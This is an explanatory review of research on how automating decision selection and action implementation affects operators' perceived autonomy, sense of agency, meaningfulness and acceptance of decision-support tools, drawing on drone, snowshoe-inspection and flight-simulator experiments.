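# Why automating the choice and the action can lower operators' sense of autonomy and their acceptance of decision-support tools

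## What does it mean to automate a stage of a decision?

A decision-support tool is a computer system that helps a person make a decision or carry one out. Air traffic controllers use software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close together, and loan officers use programs that score applicants. Some tools only collect and display information. Others recommend an action, and some take the action themselves. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have spent decades measuring how this division of labour affects speed, errors and workload. Some of them, along with work psychologists, have also studied how it feels to the operator, the person who works with the tool and has to supervise it or answer for the result. They suspect that operators feel less in control of their work when a tool chooses and acts for them, and that this makes them less willing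 to accept the tool.

That idea is hard to check largely because its terms are ambiguous. "Automation" covers very different kinds of help, "autonomy" sometimes means the machine's rather than the operator's, and "acceptance" can mean an attitude toward a tool, a plan to use it or a record of actual use.

### Four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out the standard way of dividing up the work in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate some functions more than others.

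A hypothetical ambulance dispatcher works without a decision-support tool. She writes down the caller's address, finds it on a map, judges how urgent the call is, picks a vehicle and radios the crew. Her employer then automates the job one stage at a time.

- The tool maps calls (information acquisition). It plots each caller and each ambulance on a screen. The dispatcher still decides which call is worst, whether two calls concern the same crash, and which vehicle should go. She still radios the crew.
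- The tool ranks the calls by urgency (information analysis). She can disagree with the ranking, and she still picks the vehicle and radios the crew. Her attention now goes first to whatever sits at the top of the list, though.
- The tool proposes a vehicle (decision selection). What remains for her to decide is whether the proposal is good enough or another vehicle would be better. She still sends it herself.
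- The tool sends the vehicle (action implementation). She watches the screen and deals with whatever goes wrong. How much she still decides depends on whether the tool waits for her, which the four stages alone leave open. She may well still answer for the result.

The last two stages, choosing and acting, are usually automated together, but they don't have to be. A dispatcher could pick the vehicle herself and let the software alert the crew and load the route. The distinction matters because a person might mind losing the choice but be glad not to have to radio the crew.

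Parasuraman and his colleagues meant the model as a guide for designers. They pointed out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can create new coordination work. They judged a design first by its effects on human performance, then by its reliability and the consequences of bad decisions. How the operator feels about giving up a choice was not one of the main criteria, and researchers studying autonomy have since tried to fill roughly this gap.

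### From consent to veto to no say

Within decision selection, a tool can do a little or nearly everything. The scale that most researchers use for this goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. It has ten levels. Here they are in the dispatcher's terms:

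| Level | What the tool does | What the dispatcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the choice | Work out the options, choose, send |
| 2 | Lists every possible vehicle | Choose any of them, send |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choose from the few, send |
| 4 | Suggests one vehicle | Take the suggestion or not, send |
| 5 | Suggests one and sends it if she approves | Consent or refuse |
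| 6 | Sends its choice unless she objects in time | Veto within the time limit |
| 7 | Sends its choice, then tells her | Learn of it afterwards |
| 8 | Sends its choice, tells her if she asks | Ask |
| 9 | Sends its choice, tells her if its program calls for it | Wait to hear |
| 10 | Sends its choice and ignores her | Nothing |

A dispatcher can stop an ambulance from leaving at both level 5 and level 6, but level 5 requires her consent, while level 6 only gives her a veto. The difference matters when she doesn't respond. Suppose she is on the phone with a frightened caller when a proposal comes up. At level 5 the ambulance doesn't leave until she approves it, which keeps a patient waiting, whereas at level 6 it leaves when the time runs out, whether or not she has looked. A five-second veto window may be worth very little during a busy shift, so the length of the window probably matters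 as much as the level number.

The dispatcher can veto the tool's decision at level 6 but not at level 7 or above, where the levels differ only in how much she finds out. She might still be able to call an ambulance back by radio, but that would be a new decision of her own, made after the tool's decision had taken effect.

From level 5 upwards, the scale mixes choosing with acting, and the levels near the top mostly concern what the machine reports to the person. Critics also object that a single scale assumes the person must lose whatever control the machine gains. The numbers only rank the levels, so the step from 5 to 6 need not be as large for the dispatcher as the step from 2 to 3.

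Researchers often combine stage and level into one measure, the degree of automation. It rises when the machine does more of a given stage, and also when the machine moves into a later stage. A tool that maps calls and proposes a vehicle has a higher degree of automation than one that only maps them. But one tool might rank every call with no human input and stop there, while another leaves the ranking to the dispatcher and offers her a short list of vehicles. There is no agreed way to decide which of these has the higher degree of automation, because the first does more of an early stage and the second does a little of a later one.

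Researchers also use the word "level" loosely. In *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023) tested people in a simulated smart home with four levels of automation. At the first level the system does nothing, at the second it shows information about possible actions, at the third it recommends actions that the user can choose or modify, and at the fourth it performs them. As the level rises, the machine moves from analysing to selecting to implementing, so an effect of "level" in such a study is at least partly an effect of stage, and readers have to look at what the tool did to know what the experiment varied.

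### Authority, autonomy and agency

The table describes the dispatcher's objective authority, meaning what the system and her employer's rules permit her to decide and to stop. Anyone can check this by reading the manual or trying the buttons. Her perceived autonomy and sense of agency, however, exist only in her experience. Perceived autonomy is the feeling that she has real choices and originates her own actions, while sense of agency is the feeling that her action caused an outcome.

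A dispatcher's authority, perceived autonomy and sense of agency do not always match. Suppose the tool works at level 5, and her manager questions her every time she refuses a proposal. She has full authority to refuse but may feel that she has no choice. Suppose instead that her supervisor orders her to send vehicle 12. She presses the button and sees it pull out of the station at once. Her sense of agency may be strong because she made the vehicle move, while her perceived autonomy is low because she would have sent another. The reverse can also happen. She may freely choose to switch on automatic dispatch before a quiet night shift because she is convinced that the tool is faster than she is at night. Yet when an ambulance leaves at 3 a.m., she may not feel that she sent it.

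Most work on perceived autonomy is based on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) centers on the proposal that people have three innate psychological needs: competence, relatedness (connection with others) and autonomy. They define a need as something people must have for psychological growth and well-being, whether or not they consciously value it. Many people stay healthy without power or status, but Deci and Ryan hold that nobody does so without autonomy.

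Self-determination theorists use "autonomy" to mean volition, or acting in a way that fits one's sense of self. They argue that other psychologists wrongly equate it with independence or individualism. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, describe it as a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions. Choice usually helps, but a choice between unwanted options gives no autonomy. People can also feel autonomous with only one option if they accept its value or find it interesting.

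For the dispatcher, this means her reasons for following a proposal matter as much as the number of vehicles on her screen. Ryan and Deci arrange the reasons for doing something that isn't enjoyable in itself along a scale. She might follow the tool because her employer punishes refusals (external regulation) or because she would feel guilty if she overrode it and a patient died (introjected regulation). She might believe that it saves lives (identified regulation), or that belief might fit with everything else she cares about in her work (integrated regulation). The first two count as controlled and the last two as autonomous. So on this theory, whether a tool that selects the action lowers perceived autonomy depends on whether the operator endorses what the tool is doing.

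The evidence for the theory is extensive and mostly concerns people controlling other people. Deci and Ryan review experiments in which rewards, threats, surveillance, evaluation and deadlines each reduced intrinsic motivation, the willingness to do something for its own interest. Offering a choice increased it. They argue that pressure makes people feel that their behaviour is caused by something outside them rather than by themselves. They acknowledge that the effect of rewards remains controversial, although a meta-analysis of 128 studies that they co-wrote supported it. One experiment they describe closely parallels the claim about automation. Reeve and Deci had people compete at solving puzzles, some under pressure to win and some not. The pressured group showed less intrinsic motivation, and differences in how autonomous people felt statistically accounted for the effect.

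It is an open question whether software affects operators the way a pushy experimenter affects participants, since only the experimenter wants something from the person. An operator could take a greyed-out button as pressure, as useful information, or as an ordinary part of the interface.

The questionnaires also don't quite match the theory. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) studied people overseeing a simulated delivery drone with a tool that disabled some of their possible actions. It measured perceived autonomy with two items, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently." The other, which was reverse-scored, was about whether the available actions restricted participants so much that they could hardly make their own decisions. Both items suit the task, but the first is about independence,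 which Deci and Ryan carefully distinguish from autonomy. Participants could answer the second correctly just by noticing that five of the six buttons don't work, whatever they felt about it. Low scores on items like these may therefore partly reflect participants' actual authority, which the experimenters deliberately varied.

In this literature, engineers use "autonomy" for how far a machine acts without a person, while psychologists use it for a person's sense of acting freely. Both senses can appear in one paragraph. When Faas and colleagues review earlier work, they mention "high-autonomy decision support systems", meaning the machine's autonomy, one sentence before a finding about users' perceived autonomy. A headline such as "autonomy reduces intention to use" could therefore mean that people are less willing to use machines that act independently, or that people who feel free are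 less willing to use machines. "Machine autonomy" is a safer term for the engineers' sense.

### Liking a tool, planning to use it and relying on it

Acceptance here means willingness to have and use a tool. Researchers usually measure it by asking people about their attitudes or whether they intend to use the tool. Reliance is what the operator does with the tool, such as following its output, checking it, overriding it or switching the tool off. A dispatcher who says in a survey that she would rather not have the tool, but follows nearly all its proposals because calls keep coming in, has low acceptance and high reliance. Halvachi and colleagues treat trust as confidence in a system and readiness to rely on it where there is risk, and they count it among the causes of acceptance.

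Most questionnaires on acceptance descend from the technology acceptance model, which the information systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why office workers did or didn't take up new software. According to Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), in *Technology Acceptance Model*, a system's features shape two beliefs, perceived usefulness (the system would improve my performance) and perceived ease of use (using it would be free of effort). These beliefs shape the intention to use the system, which leads to use. Ease of use also makes a system seem more useful. Davis did the work in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* because most measures then in use had not been validated, so nobody knew how they related to what people did with computers.

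The resulting questionnaire has six items for each belief. In the first usefulness item, respondents rate how likely it is that the product "would enable me to accomplish tasks more quickly" at work (MeasuringU, *Measuring Usefulness*). A related questionnaire measures ease of use with items such as "It is easy to use" and "Using it is effortless" (HRI Scale Database, *USE Questionnaire*, 2025).

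Neither of the model's two beliefs is about autonomy. On its own, the model suggests that automating the choice and the action should increase acceptance, at least for a tool that works well. Sending an ambulance takes less effort when the tool picks the vehicle and alerts the crew, so ease of use should go up, and so should the intention to use the tool. To explain why automating the choice would put operators off, we would have to add loss of autonomy to the model, and that loss would have to outweigh the convenience. A later version includes "perception of external control", but Marikyan and Papagiannidis define this as access to the resources and technical support a person needs to use the system, not autonomy.

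Usefulness surveys can also measure control unintentionally. The HRI Scale Database lists "It gives me more control over the activities in my life" as a usefulness item. A dispatcher who resents losing the choice might rate that item low, which would count as a lower rating of the tool's usefulness. Items like this make it hard to tell a loss of autonomy from a loss of usefulness, even though the two call for different remedies.

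Intentions only partly predict behaviour. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) followed users for 14 weeks, and by the end the correlation between intention and use was 0.63. That is high for a questionnaire, but it means intention accounted for only about 40% of the variance in use. Marikyan and Papagiannidis report a similar figure, about 36%, for the later version of the model. Some early tests relied on people's own reports of how much they used a system. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* instead measured "acceptance" by recorded use of an electronic mail system, so it helps to check what each study measured before comparing them.

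Whether someone uses a program is also a cruder measure than how much they rely on its advice. An office worker in the 1980s could choose whether to open the email program. The dispatcher may have the tool running all day because her employer requires it, so her reliance is visible only in which proposals she checks or refuses. At level 7 and above, she can't refuse any. She then relies on the tool completely unless she can switch it off, and an observer can learn almost nothing from that reliance about her opinion of the tool.

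### Three links

With the terms apart, the claim becomes a chain, and any of its links could break while the others hold.

1. Automation lowers perceived autonomy. To test this, experimenters can assign operators at random to tools that differ only in whether the machine selects or implements the action, and then ask how autonomous the operators feel. The link fails if the answers don't differ. If autonomy falls just as far when a tool only maps and ranks the calls, then automation may matter but the stage does not.
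2. Lower perceived autonomy reduces acceptance. This is harder to test, because nobody can assign a feeling at random. It isn't enough that autonomy and acceptance both fall when automation rises, since automation could be lowering each of them separately. Better evidence would come from changing how autonomous people feel while the tool keeps doing the same work, for instance by explaining the reasons for its proposals to one group and not to another. The link fails if willingness to use the tool doesn't move.
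3. Acceptance governs reliance. Here researchers have to record what operators do with a tool's output and compare it with what they said about the tool beforehand. The link fails if those who disliked it follow it as often as everyone else.

The links need separate tests because the overall effect can be weak even when each link is fairly strong. If the chain were the only route from automation to reliance, and every relationship in it were linear, the overall effect in standardised units would be the product of the three links. With made-up values of −0.5 for automation on autonomy and 0.5 for autonomy on acceptance, and the 0.63 between intention and use from Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, the product is about −0.16. An experiment with a few dozen operators would probably miss an effect that small.

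## Do people feel less autonomous when the machine makes the choice?

Two experiments tested the first link directly. Faas and colleagues, whose questionnaire items came up earlier, used a simulated delivery drone. Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2024), in *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, trained students to inspect snowshoes. Each team gave everyone the same job and varied how much of the choice a machine made. People still had to press the button or handle the snowshoe themselves, so the results concern decision selection and don't show what happens when the machine also acts without waiting for anyone.

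### Six buttons, not all of them working

Faas and colleagues recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of a drone flying itself. Towards the end of each video, the weather worsened, the camera failed, or an obstacle came too close. A sound alerted the participant, and ten seconds later six buttons appeared, which could make the drone fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular location. The participant had seven seconds to choose, and in the first nine rounds exactly one action would save the drone.

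A simulated AI left one, two, four or all six buttons live, depending on the group, and greyed out the rest. The right action was always live, so people with a single live button could save the drone every time by pressing it, or refuse and let it crash. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a single live button is roughly level 5, where the person can only consent or refuse, and six live buttons are roughly level 2.

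Participants filled in the questionnaire, including the two items on autonomy, after the first, fifth, ninth and tenth rounds.

The number of live buttons affected perceived autonomy (H = 38.35, p < .001). People with one live button felt less autonomous than people with two, four or six. H comes from the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers from lowest to highest and checks whether low ranks are more concentrated in some groups than chance would explain. With four groups, an H above about 7.8 is significant. Here, group membership explains roughly 13% of the variation in ranks, which is a moderate effect. People with one live button also found the work less meaningful than the other groups did (H = 15.52, p = .001), although the difference from the four-button group was not significant. Motivation, measured with one item about having fun, did not differ between groups.

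The one-button group also made far more correct decisions (H = 128.88) and made them faster. This gain depended entirely on the AI being perfect, since the only live button was always the right one. If the tool had sometimes left the wrong button live, it would have led people into crashes just as quickly. The other groups found the task hard. By the researchers' regression estimates, people with two live buttons got the first decision right about half the time, which is what they would have achieved by guessing.

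*AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) is a later, retitled version of the paper for a computing conference. Its main findings are unchanged, but it isn't a replication because it reports the same experiment on the same 274 people.

### From two buttons to one

How autonomous people felt barely changed when the number of live buttons fell from six to two, but changed a lot when it fell from two to one. The table gives the average ratings on the seven-point scale, calculated from Faas and colleagues' published regression coefficients.

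| Live buttons | After round 1 | After round 5 | After round 9 | After round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 | 4.36 |
| 4 | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| 6 | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.79 |

Averaged over the four questionnaires, the ratings are about 4.1, 4.7, 4.7 and 4.9. The second button added roughly 0.6 points, and the next four together added roughly 0.2. If autonomy rose steadily with the number of options, those four would have added several times as much as the second. This looks like a threshold. People seem to care about having some choice, and much less about how many options they have.

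That reading calls for caution. With under 70 people per group, the study could easily miss a modest difference between two buttons and six. And because there is no number of buttons between one and two, the experiment can't separate a true threshold from a steep curve that flattens quickly. Varying how good the second option is could help tell them apart. In this study the extra options were appealing, because Faas and colleagues kept available the actions that participants in an earlier drone study had chosen most often. People given the right action and an obviously absurd one might feel no freer than people with a single button. Or they might feel as free as the two-button group did, which worries Faas and colleagues because a designer could then keep operators content with "pseudo-choices" that make no practical difference.

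The one-button group could also refuse the action, but refusing could not save the drone, and participants across all four groups refused every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Having this option did not bring the one-button group's perceived autonomy up to the level of the other groups. This matters for real jobs, where the formal right to refuse is often all the authority an operator has.

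Ratings of responsibility showed the same threshold. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), the same participants rated how responsible they were for the crash in the last round. People with one live button felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. The ratings are consistent with the threshold, but they add little further evidence for it because they come from the same people in the same session.

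This pattern may also be specific to picking from a list. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, a 2025 study of a robot that shares control of a movement with its user, found that people's sense of agency fell as the robot took over more of the movement. The change seemed to come in the middle of the range, with little difference at either end. The comparison is limited because the study measured agency, which is different from perceived autonomy, and its users shared a movement instead of choosing between buttons. Still, it doesn't support a general rule that people are fine until they lose the last bit of control.

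The table suggests that the effect on autonomy grew mostly in the early rounds, although Faas and colleagues describe it as growing over time. After the first round, the gaps between the one-button group and the others were small enough to be chance. By the fifth round they had doubled or tripled, and after that they didn't widen consistently. The gaps grew mainly because ratings rose among people who had a choice. In the one-button group, ratings fell by only 0.2 between the first and fifth rounds, which was not significant. A few rounds of practice may have made people with options feel more in charge, while people with a single button had nothing to practise.

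### Does success make people feel autonomous?

Within the groups that had a choice, people who felt more autonomous also saved more drones. Each extra point on the autonomy scale was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy. Faas and colleagues take this as support for the common view in work psychology that autonomy helps people perform. But saving more drones could easily have made people feel more autonomous.

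After each decision, participants learned whether the drone had crashed and then rated their autonomy. One of the two items was about being able to decide independently how to prevent crashes. Someone who has just watched a drone crash has good reason to rate that item low, however free the choice was.

The tenth round offers a rough test of whether success makes people feel more autonomous. Faas and colleagues rigged it so that every action led to a crash, because they wanted everyone to experience at least one. If success does feed the feeling of autonomy, ratings should drop between the ninth and tenth rounds. They dropped by about 0.3 with one live button, 0.45 with two and 0.3 with six, and hardly changed with four. This is only weak support, because everyone crashed, which leaves no comparison group, and the published analysis compares each round with the first, not the tenth with the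 ninth.

However, success alone isn't enough to make people feel autonomous. The one-button group saved nearly every drone for nine rounds and still gave the lowest autonomy ratings at every point, so success cannot explain why this group felt less autonomous than the others. Maybe success only makes people feel autonomous when they can credit it to their own decision. If it helps even without that, it raised the one-button group's ratings, and losing the choice reduces people's sense of autonomy by more than the measured difference.

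Success might explain the correlation within the other groups. Skill might too, because people who understood the sensor readings would both choose better and feel more able to decide for themselves. The data are public, so someone could check whether the autonomy rating after round five predicts decisions in rounds six to nine among people with the same record up to then. Without such a check, the correlation is poor evidence that raising autonomy improves decisions. Given the order of the questions, I suspect most of the correlation comes from success and skill.

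### Learning to inspect snowshoes

Passalacqua and colleagues ran their experiment with 102 undergraduates in a training factory in Aix-en-Provence and analysed data from 100 of them. Each student played the last of four workers on an assembly line. Thirty snowshoes arrived 90% complete, and six of them had a defect. The student scanned each snowshoe, checked it for mistakes by the previous workers, recorded on a screen whether it had a defect and, if it didn't, finished the assembly.

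The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three versions of this training. Some inspected the snowshoes without any AI. Others had to accept an AI's decision about whether each snowshoe was defective (full automation of decision selection). The rest got a suggestion from the AI and made the final decision themselves (partial automation). The students then inspected a second batch of thirty snowshoes without the AI, to test what they had learned.

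The researchers measured autonomy with three items from a workplace empowerment questionnaire, rated on a five-point scale. The kind of training affected how autonomous students felt (F(2,94) = 3.80, p = .026), accounting for about 8% of the variance left after controlling for personality. Students who received suggestions felt more autonomous than students whose AI decided for them (p = .024).

The other comparisons give the claim less support. Students whose AI decided for them did not feel reliably less autonomous than students who had no AI (t = −1.72, p = .266). The difference was in the expected direction, but it would have missed the usual significance cut-off even without the correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people feel less autonomous with a tool that decides than with one that suggests, but it doesn't establish that they feel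 less autonomous than they would with no tool.

Passalacqua and colleagues suggest that checking thirty snowshoes unaided is so repetitive that it may have lowered the sense of autonomy in the group without AI. That's plausible, though it would mean the questionnaire was partly measuring boredom. A simpler possibility is that the study was too small to detect the difference. It had about 33 students per group, half as many as the drone experiment, where the equivalent comparison between one live button and six showed a clear difference.

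Feelings of competence did not differ between the groups (F(2,94) = 1.61, p = .206). All three groups averaged above 4.25 out of 5, so the task was probably too easy for a difference to show. Intrinsic motivation did not differ either (p = .236).

### A tool that is always right

The two AI groups are hard to compare because they differed in how reliable their tool was as well as in who made the decision. The AI that decided was always right, whereas the AI that suggested caught only 83% of the defects. Either difference could have affected how autonomous participants felt.

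The gap in reliability was small in practice. The suggesting AI missed one of six defects and never raised a false alarm, so it was right about 29 of 30 snowshoes. But the researchers told participants the 83% figure beforehand, and that may have mattered more than the single miss. A student who knows that the tool overlooks defects has a reason to examine every snowshoe and may need to overrule the tool. If the suggesting AI had been perfect, she would have had the same authority but no reason to use it, so some of her sense of autonomy might come from the tool's fallibility.

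The bias could also go in the opposite direction. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, varied the level of automation and its reliability across three experiments. Participants' sense of agency was lower when more was automated, but it was higher when the automation was more reliable. If perceived autonomy behaves similarly, the perfect AI's reliability should have raised it, yet the students with that AI still reported less autonomy than those with the flawed one. Losing the decision would then reduce perceived autonomy by more than the measured difference between the two groups.

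These results can't show which of these effects was bigger. An experiment could separate them by testing all four combinations, with a perfect and an imperfect version of both the deciding and the suggesting AI. The drone experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the choice, because its AI never removed the right action in the first nine rounds for people in any group.

The confound probably matters even more for what the students learned. In the second batch, students who had trained with the deciding AI were worse at spotting defects than those who had trained with suggestions (p = .022) or without AI, although the second difference narrowly missed significance (p = .052). Passalacqua and colleagues conclude that people need to practise making the decision. That seems right but incomplete, because students who knew that their AI missed defects also had more reason to practise looking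 for them. The degrees of freedom in this test (F(2,27) = 5.65) imply that it covered only about 33 people, or eleven per group, probably because the training was part of a larger experiment with nine conditions. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of this effect.

### Feeling less autonomous with the choice intact

A few studies suggest that decision-support tools sometimes lower operators' sense of autonomy substantially even when they leave the choice to the operator. Losing the choice may therefore not fully explain the effect.

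de Vreede, Raghavan and de Vreede (2021), in *Design Foundations for AI Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 423 students to solve a logic puzzle in which they assigned roles and working hours to four employees. A chatbot supplied the clues. For half of the students it provided them all automatically, and for the other half it asked whether they wanted more information and of what kind. Everyone had access to the same clues, and nobody got a recommended answer. In the terms used here, the chatbot automated information acquisition and left the decision to the student.

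Faas and colleagues summarise the study by de Vreede and colleagues as showing that people with always-on support felt less autonomous but performed better. The published statistics are harder to interpret. De Vreede and colleagues report that perceived autonomy differed between the groups (t = −3.82) and treat this as proof that their manipulation worked. Their second manipulation, of how personal the chatbot seemed, also reportedly worked as intended, but its difference has the opposite sign (t = 4.90). If they subtracted the groups in the same order both times, students who could ask for clues felt *less* autonomous than students who got them automatically. They may have switched the order, but the text gives no group averages that would settle it.

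The evidence for a link with performance is similarly weak. The raw correlation between perceived autonomy and accuracy was almost zero (0.03). A negative relationship (−0.16) appeared only in a statistical model that also included how competent students felt and how well they related to the chatbot. These results make it hard to conclude that autonomy harms decisions, and they don't support the positive link in the drone study either. Students who felt more autonomous did tend to be more satisfied with the chatbot, but satisfaction is closer to acceptance than to performance.

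*The Transparency Paradox* reports an experiment in which 557 business students made organisational decisions with AI recommendations. Students who received detailed reasons for each recommendation felt slightly less autonomous than those who received minimal explanation (3.73 against 3.84, d = −0.19), even though both groups still made the decisions themselves. One explanation is that a well-argued recommendation is harder to go against, even for someone who is free to do so. The effect reversed among people who scored high on openness to experience.

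Uncertainty about who decides can have a similar effect. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held design workshops about overseeing an AI that grades student answers. Participants could choose how to oversee the AI, but they felt less in control because it was unclear what they had the right to decide and who was accountable.

A drop in perceived autonomy therefore isn't a reliable sign that a tool has taken over the choice. Still, removing the last alternative in the drone study had a much larger effect than giving the business students a detailed explanation.

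### Whether the work seems worth doing

In the drone study, the gap between the groups in perceived meaningfulness kept growing, whereas the gap in autonomy had mostly opened by round five. Participants rated how important and meaningful their work was. The one-button group's ratings fell steadily, from 4.96 after the first round to 4.86, 4.72 and finally 4.53, while the six-button group's rose from 5.27 to 5.38. The gap therefore grew from about 0.3 points to 0.85. The unavoidable crash happened before the final rating, but the trend was already present by round nine. Participants had overseen drones for only about ten minutes.

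The snowshoe results were similar. Passalacqua and colleagues found no effect on intrinsic motivation, but students who received suggestions scored higher on identified regulation, which means seeing the value in the task, than students whose AI decided for them (p = .029). In both experiments, people without a real decision to make enjoyed the task about as much as everyone else but saw less value in it. An employer who only asks whether staff enjoy working with the tool could miss this difference.

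People can have autonomy and still find little meaning in their work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had plenty of freedom and rated their autonomy highly, but for the first several weeks many of them found the work repetitive and mostly pointless. They couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything, and one complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The purpose became clearer to them after the researchers used their feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, though they still doubted how much difference they made. Eight tutors are too few for statistics, and their questionnaire answers were less negative than their comments. Still, the one-button group might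 similarly have felt useless because anyone could have pressed the button, whether or not they minded losing the choice.

Other recent work suggests that several features of AI at work affect how meaningful people find their jobs. In an experiment with 269 people, Lee, Yin and colleagues linked relying on AI to less ownership and meaning, and they report that active collaboration softens the effect (abstract in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*). Nikolova (2026), in *Let Me Check on You*, studied AI that monitors workers rather than making decisions for them. In that study, 2,172 Dutch adults judged workplaces that differed only in how they monitored safety. They expected work to be less meaningful where an AI did the monitoring, alone or with a human supervisor, than where a human did it alone.

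In *Endorsement-Autonomy Rather Than Choice-Autonomy Makes Work Meaningful*, Martela and Lysova (2026) distinguish the autonomy of having options from the autonomy of endorsing what one does, much as Deci and Ryan do. In four preregistered experiments, endorsement predicted meaningful work more strongly than choice did. The drone questionnaire had no item on whether participants agreed with what the AI was doing, so we can't tell whether someone who thought the single live button was a sensible safety measure would have found the work any less meaningful.

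## Do people still feel they caused the outcome when the machine chooses or acts?

In the drone and snowshoe experiments, people always made the final movement themselves. Some experiments on the sense of agency let the machine do that too, so they test more of the claim. But they measure something narrower, which is whether people feel they caused the outcome. A dispatcher who sends the vehicle her supervisor ordered can feel that she caused the outcome without feeling free. A drop in the sense of agency therefore isn't direct evidence of a drop in perceived autonomy, even if losing the same choice can cause both.

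Aviation prompted much of this work. In their review *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012) note that some pilots complain that automation turns them into a "button pusher". People who supervise automated systems often struggle to take over when the automation fails, and the review proposes that a weakened sense of agency may be partly why.

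### Where the feeling comes from

People can move a hand without feeling a sense of agency over the movement. When Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated the brains of conscious patients, the patients made complex movements that looked voluntary, but they felt that Penfield had "pulled" the movements out of them.

Psychologists have two main explanations of what else the feeling of agency requires. According to the comparator model, the brain predicts the result of a movement and compares the prediction with what happens, and a match produces the feeling. Daniel Wegner's theory instead treats the feeling as an inference. People feel that they caused something if they thought of it beforehand, the thought fits what happened, and nothing else is a plausible cause. In one experiment that Berberian and colleagues describe, participants typed random letters without seeing the screen and then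 rated how much they had authored various words. They claimed more authorship of "deer", which they had read shortly before, even though none of the words had appeared in their typing.

The two theories make different predictions about a tool that chooses an action and leaves the person to confirm it. The simplest version of the comparator model predicts that the person will keep their sense of agency as long as pressing the button has the expected result. Wegner's theory predicts a weaker sense of agency, because the thought came from the tool, which is now a rival cause.

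### Asking people and timing them

Researchers can measure agency by asking people how far they caused something, but people may answer by working out who did what or by guessing what the experimenter expects. Many researchers therefore also use intentional binding, an illusion about time. When someone presses a key and a tone follows, the press seems to happen later than it did and the tone earlier, so the gap between them seems shorter. Researchers measure this by asking people when each event happened or how long the gap was.

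Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002 that the gap between a voluntary action and its outcome seems shorter than it is, an effect called intentional binding. When they used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make people's fingers move involuntarily, the gap seemed longer. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* explains that researchers went on to use binding as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, but now disagree about whether it depends on intention at all.

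### An autopilot that takes over step by step

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace lab, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, watched their plane follow a set path until another aircraft got in the way. The participant or the machine then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The machine took over these three steps one at a time.

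| Setting | Chooses the heading | Sets it with the wheel | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and implementation | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full automatic control | Machine | Machine | Machine |

The software detected the conflict in all four settings, so the experiment varied only the last two stages of automation. The second setting automated decision selection, and the third and fourth also automated action implementation.

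A green light and a sound marked when the new heading took effect. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, participants saw a message showing whether they had resolved the conflict. They then estimated the delay between their keypress and the message on a scale from zero to three seconds. Under full automation they had no keypress to time, so they estimated the delay from the green light. After nine trials in a setting, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the avoiding manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

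As the machine took over each additional step, the ratings fell (F(3,36) = 46.2, p < .01) and the estimated delays grew longer (F(3,36) = 26.15, p < .01). Both effects are very large. After accounting for stable differences between people, the level of automation explains about 79% of the remaining variation in the ratings and 69% in the delay estimates.

Berberian and colleagues also correlated each participant's ratings with their time estimates across the four settings. The average correlation was −0.84, meaning that people gave shorter estimates in the settings where they felt more responsible. But each correlation has only four points, and any two quantities that change steadily across four settings will correlate strongly. The result therefore shows that both measures respond to automation, but not that they measure the same thing.

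At the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, the level of automation had no significant effect on the estimates. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding happens within a window of time that depends on the task. That explanation is possible, but the result is surprising because other studies had found that binding weakens as delays get longer. The time estimates therefore provide little evidence about tools that respond in under a second. The ratings can't isolate the effect at the shortest delay, because participants gave only one rating for each setting, after experiencing all three delays.

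### Pressing the button without making the choice

In three of the four settings, the participants' final steps were the same. They pressed the button, saw the green light and waited for the message. Yet they felt less responsible when the machine had chosen the heading, and even less when it had also set the wheel. A simple comparison of expected and actual results can't explain this difference. Berberian and colleagues conclude that generating options, choosing one and carrying it out all contribute to the sense of control.

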